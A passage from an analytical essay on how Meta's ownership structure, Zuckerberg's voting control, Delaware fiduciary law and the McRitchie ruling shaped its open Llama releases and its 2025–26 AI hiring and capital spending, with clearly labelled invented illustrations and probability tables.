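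Bebchuk and Kastiel cite evidence that companies with unequal voting rights trade at lower prices than other companies when they go public and for at least five years afterwards. In earlier work they argued that the benefits of a founder's control shrink over time while the costs grow, and they cite later studies that support this. Facebook had been public for more than ten years by 2023. The article discloses that Bebchuk was an expert witness in the litigation over Facebook's 2016 plan, so he is not a fully independent observer.

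Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the best-known case for founder control in 2016. As Bebchuk and Kastiel summarise it, secure control can increase a company's value because it lets a talented founder carry out a strategy and use skills that produce superior returns. Investors may be unable to recognise a good idea until it has succeeded, as with Facebook's refusal to sell to Yahoo. It is much less clear that Zuckerberg had comparable insight into AI, and his success with social networks in his twenties is weak evidence that he did.

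Both sides of this debate are mainly concerned with returns to shareholders. A founder's control can either increase or reduce harm to outsiders. Suppose Zuckerberg wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and the delay would cost Meta $10 billion. His share of the cost would be $1.35 billion, and other investors would pay the rest even if they objected. A controller with a small stake therefore bears little of the cost of his decisions, whether he acts from conscience or ambition. A one-share, one-vote structure would have made Meta's conduct depend less on Zuckerberg's character, but that would be an improvement only if the investors and directors who gained influence would have been more careful than he was.

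The law offers little extra protection in either case. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that a 2025 Delaware law treats shareholders as controllers only if they have at least a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board. With 13.5% of the votes, Zuckerberg would probably fall outside that definition, however much influence he kept as founder and chief executive. Another article on the blog, *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, argues that courts should review even ordinary business decisions more closely where a small-minority controller can remove directors. Courts now reserve close review mainly for conflicts of interest, such as a controller's sale of property to the company, and publishing an AI model does not normally involve one.

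### Owners of the whole market

The argument that dispersed investors should restrain dangerous AI rests on their ownership of other companies. An index fund that owns part of Meta also owns part of the banks, insurers, hospital chains and shops that a Meta model might damage, so the fund can lose money from harm that Meta itself doesn't pay for.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel described this interest in a 1991 book on corporate law, writing that a diversified investor is "not interested in maximizing one firm's value" at another's expense, as quoted by Laster. Madison Condon applied the idea to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). She argued that an investor who owns shares in oil companies and in thousands of businesses that a hotter climate would damage can gain by making the oil companies cut emissions, even if the oil companies' shares fall. Jeffrey Gordon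 has argued more generally that large investors should vote for the good of their whole portfolio, and in particular against risks that diversification cannot remove. An AI disaster could be such a risk if it were large enough to hurt the whole economy.

Limited liability makes the difference between owning Meta and owning the market especially large. Shareholders can lose everything they put into a company, but they normally don't have to pay its unpaid debts. If Meta caused harm worth several times its own value, its shareholders would bear only part of the cost through their Meta shares, even if the courts held the company fully responsible. Investors who owned the whole market would bear some of the rest through their other shares, while those who owned only Meta could ignore it.

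### Illustration: a release worth $50 billion

The following figures are invented. Suppose that releasing a model would add $50 billion to Meta's value but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Meta could pay at most $1.5 trillion of this. For simplicity, assume that all of the money would go to people and organisations outside the stock market.

The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is twice the $50 billion benefit to Meta. But Meta's own expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Someone who owned all of Meta and nothing else would therefore expect to gain $35 billion and would accept.

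An investor who owns 7% of every listed company receives 7% of Meta's expected gain of $35 billion, but also bears 7% of any harm to other listed companies. If the total harm were $3.5 trillion, its expected cost would be $35 billion, which would cancel the gain. The investor would refuse the risk if the harm were any larger. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the holding, because the investor bears the same share of the harm as they receive of the gain.

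| Whose money is counted | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and everyone harmed | $50bn | $100bn | –$50bn |
| Owner of Meta alone | $50bn | $15bn | +$35bn |
| Owner of 7% of all listed companies, if $2tn of the harm falls on the others | $3.5bn | $2.45bn | +$1.05bn |
| Owner of 7% of all listed companies, if $5tn of the harm falls on the others | $3.5bn | $4.55bn | –$1.05bn |

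An investor who owns the whole market can still approve a release that is bad for the world. Many of the losses from an engineered disease or an attack on public services would fall on households, governments and small businesses, and a death reduces share prices only slightly, if at all. Roberto Tallarita made a similar objection to the climate argument in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). He argued that stock portfolios capture only part of the damage from climate change, and that fund managers' and directors' duties and incentives limit how much they would do about even that part.

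An open release can also benefit other companies, which get a capable model for free. If the release in the illustration saved other listed companies $10 billion, the whole-market owner would tolerate up to $4.5 trillion of harm to them instead of $3.5 trillion. But a free model may take business from rival developers in the same portfolio. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, two law professors whose work Laster discusses, warn that an owner of competing companies may want all of them to produce less and charge more. Such an owner might oppose open weights for reasons unrelated to safety, even if the model were harmless.

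The founder's position depends on how much he owns outside Meta. Suppose he cares equally about equal percentage changes in his wealth, whether he is rich or poor. The release offers him a 99% chance that his Meta shares will rise by 3.3% and a 1% chance that they will become worthless. He would refuse if more than about 95% of his wealth was in Meta, and otherwise accept. So an undiversified founder might reject this release out of self-interest while an investor with a little money in Meta, thinking only of that holding, accepted it. But the founder's caution would disappear if he expected Meta to avoid paying for the harm.

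The estimated chance of disaster matters more than any of these differences in ownership. If the investor in the illustration put it at 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $10 billion, and the release would look worthwhile to every kind of owner. No one can reliably estimate this probability for a new model, so even two index funds with identical stakes could disagree about releasing Llama, and a founder could agree with a fund manager whose stake is very different.

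### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and veteran corporate governance campaigner, sued Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Meta's other directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery. He sought to establish that directors have a legal duty to consider the interests of investors who own shares across the whole market. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that encourages investors to consider their whole portfolios, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

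Directors have fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. McRitchie argued that sensible shareholders diversify, so directors must serve them as diversified investors and avoid raising Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. He suggested that, if the court would not apply this rule to every company, it could start with those large enough to affect the whole economy.

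His examples concerned social media, not AI. Drawing on internal documents disclosed by a whistleblower, he alleged that Meta knew Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and that Zuckerberg had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would reduce both harm and user engagement. He also contrasted the $5 billion of safety spending that the board had highlighted with the $44 billion Meta spent on share buybacks in 2021. At this stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so its decision did not settle whether they were.

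Meta requires its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of its stock. Most companies want directors to own stock so that they will care about its value, but McRitchie argued that this created a conflict of interest by giving Meta's directors a reason to favour the company over the economy. Under his theory, directors with concentrated holdings would have to prove in court that their decisions had been fair to diversified investors, unless they diversified their own holdings.

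The defendants did not deny running Meta for its own benefit and argued that Delaware law required it. On 30 April 2024, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster agreed and dismissed the case. Laster reasoned that shareholders entrust directors with the money they have invested in one company, so directors must try to increase that company's long-term value. They may consider harm to workers, customers or the economy only as it affects that value. Directors still have considerable discretion, because a company that becomes a pariah for the harm it causes is unlikely to keep its value. They also may not knowingly break the law for profit.

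Laster took the problem of external harm seriously but thought company law was the wrong way to address it. Governments can ban or tax a harmful activity, whereas a company that disliked strict Delaware rules could incorporate in another state. He added that a company could adopt McRitchie's approach by writing it into its charter, and he drafted possible wording. Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat such an amendment today. Even in a widely held Meta, shareholders could not have adopted one alone, because Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it.

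The ruling did not depend on Zuckerberg's control, so the directors of a widely held Meta would have had the same duty. That duty would not have required them to publish Llama. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no conflict of interest. The board could have withheld the weights on the ground that a disaster would damage Meta's reputation, or released them to attract developers. Gordon relies on the same discretion when he argues that directors who respond to diversified investors would be safe from liability.

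### Why the preference rarely reaches the board

Investors in index funds are mostly savers, and a fund manager votes on their behalf. Stopping the release in the table's last row would save the clients of the manager with the 7% holding $1.05 billion in expectation. If the manager charges 0.05% a year, its fee income would rise by only about $500,000 a year. To earn that, it would have to study a technical question on which experts disagree, persuade Meta's board and possibly fight an election. Rival managers whose funds own the same shares would also gain, without paying for any of the work.

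A manager also runs many funds, some of which hold mainly technology companies while others own the whole market. Richard Booth, another scholar cited by Laster, asked which of many different portfolios directors are supposed to favour. A fund manager who wants to give Meta a single instruction has to answer the same question. Kahan and Rock add that if voters cannot agree on how to deal with a social problem, investors who impose their own answer through companies can expect accusations of "woke capitalism", which a large fund manager with clients of every political opinion has reason to avoid.

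Even a determined asset manager would need to influence directors and executives whose own interests lie mainly with Meta. The directors hold its stock, and the executives receive large grants of it. McRitchie complained that Meta's pay programmes reward the company's own financial results without adjusting for losses elsewhere in shareholders' portfolios. Replacing Zuckerberg with a hired chief executive on similar terms would not change this.

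The 2026 votes are consistent with this account, since the three largest index managers probably opposed most of the AI proposals. But the vote totals cannot show whether the managers had weak incentives to act or doubted that Meta's models were very dangerous. In either case, the largest owners of a widely held Meta would have said little about harm that did not affect its finances. They would have been much more likely to speak up once that harm threatened to cost Meta money through lawsuits, regulation or the loss of users and advertisers.

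## Liability and reputation: the open Llama releases

Before Meta released its first two Llama models, people inside the company worried about lawsuits, hostile regulators and bad publicity, but Zuckerberg went ahead anyway. A widely held Meta would have acted differently only if these concerns were serious enough to persuade an independent board, and if Zuckerberg needed his voting control to override them.

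### Galactica and the first Llama

In November 2022 FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, put a language model called Galactica online. FAIR had trained the model on scientific texts, but it cited nonexistent papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists were appalled, and Meta's researchers shut it down after three days, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). Less than two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but was an immediate success.

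Bad publicity stopped Galactica before most boards could have met to discuss it, but such pressure is much less useful once people have downloaded a model's weights.

Meta's leaders reportedly felt left behind by ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, proposed making its next language model open. According to Nover's *Why Meta opened up*, the legal team, then under chief legal officer Jennifer Newstead, warned that this could bring Meta more trouble with regulators, who might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using the model. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun.

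Meta nevertheless limited the February 2023 release. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta offered no licence for commercial use. LeCun explained on X that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". He did not mention legal advice. The embarrassment over Galactica probably did at least as much as the lawyers to limit the release, although one social media post is weak evidence of what Meta's leaders were thinking.

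The limits failed almost at once. Somebody posted the weights online, and the model kept spreading even after Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to contain it "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

In a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, whereas Llama wrote it. They also accepted that open models help researchers find faults and can stop a few companies from dominating AI.

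The senators gave Zuckerberg until 15 June to answer nine questions. They asked whom Meta had consulted, whether it had rules for withholding very capable models, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They also noted that Meta was already under a Federal Trade Commission order, which gave the letter more force, but they could not forbid another release. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter and told a staff meeting that Meta was still committed to an open approach to AI research.

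### The debate over Llama 2

The leak also showed Meta's leaders how many people wanted the model. Law firms could adapt it to their own work, and health companies could run it without sharing patients' data. LeCun told Goldman that people wrote that an open model could create "an entire industry, like a new internet". Messages like this reached Zuckerberg directly, and the company's leaders began weekly calls about whether to open the next version.

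LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, argued that outside developers would improve an open model quickly and cheaply, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree. In June Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the internal discussion was mainly about how to release the model, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open source AI*. That suggests that several weeks before the launch he had largely decided to release it.

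Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI team, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to people on every side. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then made the final decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023.

According to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama*, Clegg defended the release by calling Meta's language models "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence and saying that tests involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" problems. He also said that Meta did not automatically open every model, and that safety sometimes required keeping a model closed.

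LeCun's account is the best evidence of who decided, but he had argued for the release and was speaking in 2024, when Llama looked like a success. More importantly, breaking a deadlock among executives is an ordinary part of a chief executive's job and does not require ten votes per share. When Zuckerberg refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo, the board and most of the managers were against him. In 2023 his senior AI researchers were on his side, and no other director appears in Goldman's account of the debate. The episode shows that his judgement mattered, but it is much weaker evidence that his voting control did.

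### What the law required of directors

If an independent board had made the decision, its directors would have considered misuse of the model mainly as a threat to Meta, following Laster's ruling in the McRitchie case. The business judgment rule would have protected an informed decision either way. Delaware companies also routinely adopt a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains.

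This clause does not protect a director who acts in bad faith, so boards worry about a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Directors can be liable if they make no real effort to set up a way of learning about serious legal risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Negligence is not enough. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned listeria in ice cream, Delaware's Supreme Court made the duty stricter for "mission-critical" risks, which the board itself must oversee rather than leave entirely to managers.

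Courts have not clearly defined what is mission-critical. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that the category includes the risk of breaking laws that a company must obey to stay in its main business. For an ice-cream maker, that means food safety. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising based on personal data, so privacy was an obvious candidate. Publishing a language model brought in little revenue, and no American law prohibited it.

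An independent board would therefore have had good legal reasons to ask for a written risk assessment, hear the lawyers' objections and record its discussion. The senators' letter strengthened those reasons, because directors could not later claim that nobody had warned them. After taking these steps, though, they could have approved Llama 2 with little fear of personal liability. The law would have encouraged a more careful process without favouring a particular decision. It was still unclear in May 2026 how the duty applied to AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim over a board's oversight of AI risk.

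Training data was a more immediate legal problem. On 7 July 2023, eleven days before the release of Llama 2, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden filed a class action over Llama. Cooley (2023), Meta's law firm in the case, announced an early victory that December. Zuckerberg had also said that the next model would use more data from Meta's own services, which could have raised questions under the privacy order. A closed model trained on the same material would have carried much the same risks, so a board worried about them would have looked at Llama 2's training before its distribution.

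### How costly Meta's legal defeats have been

Directors in 2023 could not have known how Meta's largest cases would end, but the results show how much risk they faced. In the privacy suit that began in 2018, investors accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to the $5 billion federal settlement partly to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The suit was the first with *Caremark* claims to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

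Zuckerberg and the other directors agreed to settle for $190 million, a sum that became public in November 2025. This is less than 3% of the $7 billion or more that the investors had originally sought. The investors sued on the company's behalf, so the money goes to Meta and not to them, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports the size of the original claim and that insurers pay under the deal. The directors therefore probably lost little except time and reputation.

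The case still mattered to investors. Supporters of one share, one vote cited it in their 2026 proposal as the second-largest settlement of its kind on record, according to PRI. In a widely held Meta, directors might have feared such criticism more than the suit, because angry shareholders could have voted them out. The claim that directors protected the chief executive at the company's expense would also have been weaker, because he could not have removed them whenever he liked.

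The two jury verdicts of March 2026 were against Meta itself. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta appealed against the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

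The New Mexico case then went to a judge, who heard evidence for three weeks in May (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The judge also rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post.

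Investors seemed unconcerned at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta's shares rose about 5% in early after-hours trading following the New Mexico verdict. The jury had imposed less than a fifth of what the state wanted, so some of the rise may have been relief. Even the full $942 million equals about four days of Meta's operating profit in 2025.

But New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the American population. If every state won the same amount per person, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion, or almost two years of operating profit. That is unlikely, because states have different laws and Meta will win some cases. Still, an independent board could reasonably treat repeated lawsuits over the same product as a serious threat, even if Meta could afford to lose each one.

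### Whether Meta would pay for misuse of its weights

None of these cases concerned a downloaded model. In the New Mexico and Los Angeles cases, Meta designed and ran the services, could see how people used them and could change them at any time. Meta doesn't run the software when someone uses Llama on a private computer.

Suppose a criminal used Llama 2 to write messages that defrauded a pensioner. To win damages from Meta, the victim would need to show that the criminal had used Llama and not one of many other models. She would also have to persuade a court that Meta owed her a duty of care, that it should have foreseen the fraud, and that the criminal's choice did not relieve Meta of responsibility. Meta could reply that the criminal would have carried out the fraud without Llama. American courts are generally reluctant to make a supplier pay for a stranger's deliberate crime, although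 they sometimes do when the supplier could have foreseen it.

The senators' letter would help such a claimant because it warned Meta about fraud and malware six weeks before Llama 2 came out. Meta's licence would help the company because a ban on harmful uses may show that it took some care. Meta (2024) told the US government that the licence prohibits a range of such uses and that it had also released safety tools for its models, while acknowledging "a risk/reward tradeoff" however AI is released. But a ban in a licence will rarely stop a criminal. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement."

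In its annual report for 2023, Meta warned investors that it might not have "insight into, or control over" what other people did with its openly licensed AI. They might use it for cyberattacks, for illegal content or in ways that threatened people's safety, and Meta could not guarantee that technical measures or licence terms would prevent this. Such misuse could damage its business and reputation or "subject us to legal liability". By spring 2026 Meta had added product liability to its general AI risks and spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person) to its examples of misuse. But its warning about liability for open models had hardly changed.

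These warnings show that management had recognised the danger and told shareholders about it, but not that Meta thought a successful lawsuit was likely. Companies list many remote risks in their annual reports, partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding something. The disclosure did little to protect victims, because it mainly helps Meta defend itself against claims by its own shareholders.

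Legal liability therefore did little to discourage Meta from releasing open weights. The deterrent would have been strongest for a single disaster that investigators could trace to Llama, and weakest for thousands of small frauds. Reputation might have mattered more, since journalists and politicians can blame a company without proving causation. But by mid-2023 Meta's reputation gave it reasons both to release models and to hold them back. Scientists and senators had criticised its earlier models, while developers admired Llama and wanted more. By late 2024 many developers regarded Zuckerberg as a champion of wider access to technology, two years after critics had mocked his plans for virtual reality.

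### The case that investors could accept

OpenAI earned money by charging for access to its models, so giving them away would have destroyed part of its business. Meta had no comparable business, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama openly did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sold closed models. If Meta could have earned, say, $1 billion a year by selling access to Llama 2, that would have been less than 1% of its annual revenue of about $135 billion.

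Meta also had a defensive reason for releasing Llama openly. Its apps reach most people through phones whose software Apple and Google control. Meta told investors that Apple's 2021 changes to iOS made its ads harder to target and reduced its revenue. If one or two companies controlled the best AI models, they might gain similar power over Meta. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, a data and AI company, told Goldman that giving models away could prevent this by making them cheap and widely available.

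Open release could also attract staff, especially academics who want to publish their work, and outsiders would improve the model without pay. Meta protected itself against its largest rivals by restricting Llama 2's use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. By late 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times from sites such as Hugging Face, a library of AI models.

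Financial opinion was mixed. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the open release "a stroke of genius" and thought Meta would have taken much longer to catch up without it. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, found it "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Meta expected capital spending of as much as $40 billion in 2024 while it gave Llama away to companies such as Goldman Sachs and AT&T, and some investors could not see when it would earn enough to justify the spending.

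These opinions date from more than a year after Llama 2, when its success had made the decision look better than it might have in advance. They also show that investor pressure could have led to closed models for reasons unrelated to safety. A board that wanted an earlier return on AI spending might have asked management to keep Llama's weights private and sell access to it. But Meta's models were behind OpenAI's in 2023, so customers had little reason to pay for them, and the business case for openness was probably at its strongest.

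If a director had thought there was a 5% chance that misuse of Llama 2 would cost Meta $5 billion, as much as its 2019 federal privacy settlement, the expected cost would have been $250 million, or less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Even a small benefit to the advertising business would have covered it. The 5% is invented, but to oppose the release over misuse, a director would have needed to estimate a far higher risk or care about harm that Meta would not pay for.

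### What a widely held Meta would have done

The first Llama would probably have come out in much the same way in both alternative companies. If one share, one vote had applied from the start of 2023, a new board would have had less than two months before the February release. FAIR routinely shared its work, and LeCun had discussed this with Zuckerberg before agreeing to run the laboratory in 2013. The limited release was already a compromise between openness and caution, and few directors would have predicted how quickly it would fail.

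Llama 2 is a better test because everyone knew about the leak and the senators' concerns. In the founder-stays case, Zuckerberg would most likely have persuaded the directors to approve the release. He would have had the same researchers' support and a sound commercial argument, and the release cost little. To block it, an independent board would have had to overrule its chief executive on a product decision when the legal risk was modest and the company's own tests had found no serious danger. Investors were also recovering from a terrible year, and Meta needed to show that it was not falling behind in AI.

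A cautious board might have asked for more testing before the release. Meta planned to submit its Llama models to a hacking event at the DefCon security conference in August 2023, a few weeks after the release. The board could have reversed the order, so that outsiders tested the model before anyone downloaded it. Meta had announced partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Qualcomm around the launch, so a delay would have been easiest if the directors had asked for it before managers made those plans.

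In the founder-leaves case, a hired chief executive would have faced the same deadlock but lacked Zuckerberg's long attachment to open software and his resentment of Apple and Google. With lawyers advising caution and two senators waiting for answers, the new executive might well have repeated the research-only licence. That would have kept LeCun's team fairly happy and let the company say it had not published the model for everyone. But a hired chief executive might also have been desperate to catch up with OpenAI, and open release was one of the few quick ways to do that.

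The odds below are rough judgements, and those for the founder-leaves case are less reliable because they depend on an unknown person.

| What Meta would have done with Llama 2 | Founder stays | Founder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open release in July 2023, as happened | 65% | 25% |
| Open release some months later, after more testing | 20% | 20% |
| Research-only licence | 10% | 35% |
| Weights kept on Meta's own servers | 5% | 20% |

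These estimates rest mainly on the accounts of the executives' debate, the weak legal liability for misuse and the commercial argument for openness. There is little public evidence about the board's role. If minutes showed that the independent directors had opposed Llama 2 and that Zuckerberg had ignored them, the estimated chance of the same release in the founder-stays case would fall sharply. It would rise if the minutes showed that the directors had been enthusiastic.

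Only the option in the last row would have given much protection against criminals. The first Llama had a research-only licence, and its weights were on file-sharing sites within days. A similar licence for Llama 2 would have kept law-abiding companies from building products with it, but would probably have done little to stop anyone willing to use a leaked copy.

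## Competition: the superintelligence hiring spree and AI spending

Llama 2 cost Meta little to release, so an independent board would have had few financial reasons to stop it. Meta's decisions in 2025 and 2026 were expensive enough to worry investors whatever they thought of AI safety. It paid billions for a stake in another company to hire that company's founder, then nearly doubled its spending on data centres.

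### The hiring of 2025

After Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, Zuckerberg set out to rebuild Meta's AI staff. In June Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. The deal did not give Meta control of Scale, but it brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta as chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

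Zuckerberg approached many of the other recruits himself. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior roles came with sums like that, and that the sums were not simply signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. The Wall Street Journal reported that another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, received an offer that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate.

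These figures come largely from rivals and unnamed sources, and much of the money was in stock that a recruit would lose by leaving early. The packages cost Meta much less than its buildings and chips. If 50 people had received an average of $100 million each over four years, the cost would have been $1.25 billion a year, less than 2% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. The Scale stake cost more, about 17% of that year's operating profit.

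By October Zuckerberg was telling analysts that Meta had built the lab with "the highest talent density in the industry", as PPC Land reported.

### What the directors had to approve

Meta did not need a shareholder vote for its $14.3 billion investment or its job offers. Delaware law does not require a buyer's shareholders to approve a cash purchase. A company would normally take an investment of that size to its board or to a committee with authority to approve it. A board committee also sets the pay of the most senior executives, but the board can let officers grant stock to everyone else within agreed limits. Zuckerberg could therefore probably have made most of the offers without asking the directors about each person.

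No public record shows a director objecting to the Scale deal or the pay packages, or asking hard questions about them. An independent board would have been well placed to do so, because most directors have experience with acquisitions and pay, even though few can judge whether a model's weights are dangerous. The board could have asked why Meta should spend $14.3 billion on a company it would not control, or required board approval for any pay package above, say, $50 million.

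### Why companies spend when their rivals do

Suppose Meta has one rival, and each company must choose whether to spend heavily on AI. The invented figures below show how each combination of choices would change their long-run profits, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta holds back** | Meta 0, rival 0 | Meta –80, rival +60 |
| **Meta spends** | Meta +60, rival –80 | Meta –20, rival –20 |

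If the rival holds back, Meta gains $60 billion by spending and nothing by holding back. If the rival spends, Meta loses $20 billion by spending and $80 billion by holding back. Spending is better for Meta in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way. So both spend and each loses $20 billion, although both would have done better if neither had spent. They might try to agree on a limit, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and competition law could forbid them from making it.

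Who owns Meta makes no difference to its decision to spend on AI, because a founder, a hired manager and an investor who cared only about Meta's profits would all make the same choice.

The result depends heavily on the $80 billion loss from falling behind. If that loss were only $10 billion, Meta would do better to hold back once its rival had started spending, because spending too would cost it $20 billion. Nobody knows the true figure. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought being too slow was the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive of Alphabet, had made much the same argument in July 2024.

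Apple's managers evidently saw less danger in waiting. Apple is widely held and has no founder in charge, and its capital spending in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, or 3% of its revenue. In January 2026 it announced it would base its own models on Google's Gemini. But Apple sells the phones on which people use other companies' AI, so lagging in AI was less risky for it than for Meta, whose leaders feared depending on Apple and Google.

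Ownership matters when spending is bad for the company but good for the person in charge. In the version where falling behind costs $10 billion, matching the rival leaves Meta $10 billion worse off than holding back. Zuckerberg would bear only a small part of that loss, and he might accept it to stay in the race. An index fund that owned both companies would want both to hold back, because together they lose $40 billion if both spend. As with external harm, though, fund managers have little incentive to organise this.

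### The career reason to copy

A hired manager may match rivals even when doing so is worse for the company. Nobody can directly observe how able a manager is. In their 1990 paper *Herd Behavior and Investment*, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein assumed that able managers receive similar information and so tend to make similar choices, while poor managers act on random noise. A manager who does what others do therefore looks able. If the investment fails, investors can blame bad luck that affected everyone, but a manager who fails alone looks incompetent.

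Suppose a board would have a 10% chance of dismissing its chief executive if the company spent on AI and the spending failed across the industry, and a 60% chance if the spending succeeded elsewhere and the company had held back. A chief executive who thought the spending had only a 30% chance of success would face a 7% risk of dismissal if she spent and an 18% risk if she held back. She would spend, even though she thought the money would probably be wasted. Holding back would be safer for her only if she put the chance of success below about 14%.

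Zuckerberg did not need to spend on AI to protect his job. He was freer than almost any other chief executive to stay out of the race, and his decision to join it reflects his own beliefs and ambitions. A hired manager would not have brought those beliefs to the decision, but would have had a career reason to spend.

The same career reason would have discouraged a hired chief executive from the most unusual hiring. Every competitor built data centres in 2025, but none was known to have offered a 24-year-old researcher $250 million. The chief executive would have taken the blame alone if the recruits had quit or produced a poor model.

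### Meta's spending beside its rivals'

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes, while Microsoft and Amazon are widely held. The table gives each company's capital spending in calendar year 2025 and its first forecast for 2026, published in January or February.

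| Company | Spending in 2025 | Share of 2025 revenue | First forecast for 2026 | Forecast as a share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72bn | 36% | $115–135bn | 57–67% |
| Alphabet | $91bn | 23% | $175–185bn | 43–46% |
| Microsoft | $118bn | 39% | none for the calendar year | – |
| Amazon | $131bn | 18% | about $200bn | 28% |

The two widely held companies spent the most in dollars in 2025, and Microsoft also spent the largest share of its revenue. Founder control isn't necessary for spending on this scale.

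Meta has since raised its spending forecast several times. In July it raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion and left the top at $145 billion (Meta, 2026). In October it raised the bottom again, to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or 54% of its revenue, compared with 38% a year earlier.

Gerut also reported analysts' forecasts that technology infrastructure spending across the industry would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, with Meta accounting for about $140 billion of the 2026 total. Without Meta, the industry total would rise from roughly $332 billion to $650 billion. Meta's spending and everyone else's were therefore both set to almost double, as one would expect if the companies were mainly responding to each other and to the same opportunities.

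Competition explains the growth of Meta's spending better than its size. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent much of their computing power to customers, which helps pay for it. Meta had no comparable business in 2025 and had to recover the money mainly through advertising. If Meta had planned to spend the same share of its 2025 revenue as Alphabet, its 2026 budget would have been about $90 billion, around $50 billion less than it planned. The difference could reflect Zuckerberg's confidence, but also Meta's higher profit margins and its need to catch up.

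### The protests of 2022 and 2025

Investors have openly resisted Meta's spending at least twice. On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter Capital, which owned about 0.1% of Meta, published a letter to Zuckerberg. He asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce yearly capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion, and limit spending on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's virtual-reality project, to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta reported falling revenue and forecast capital spending of $34 to $39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

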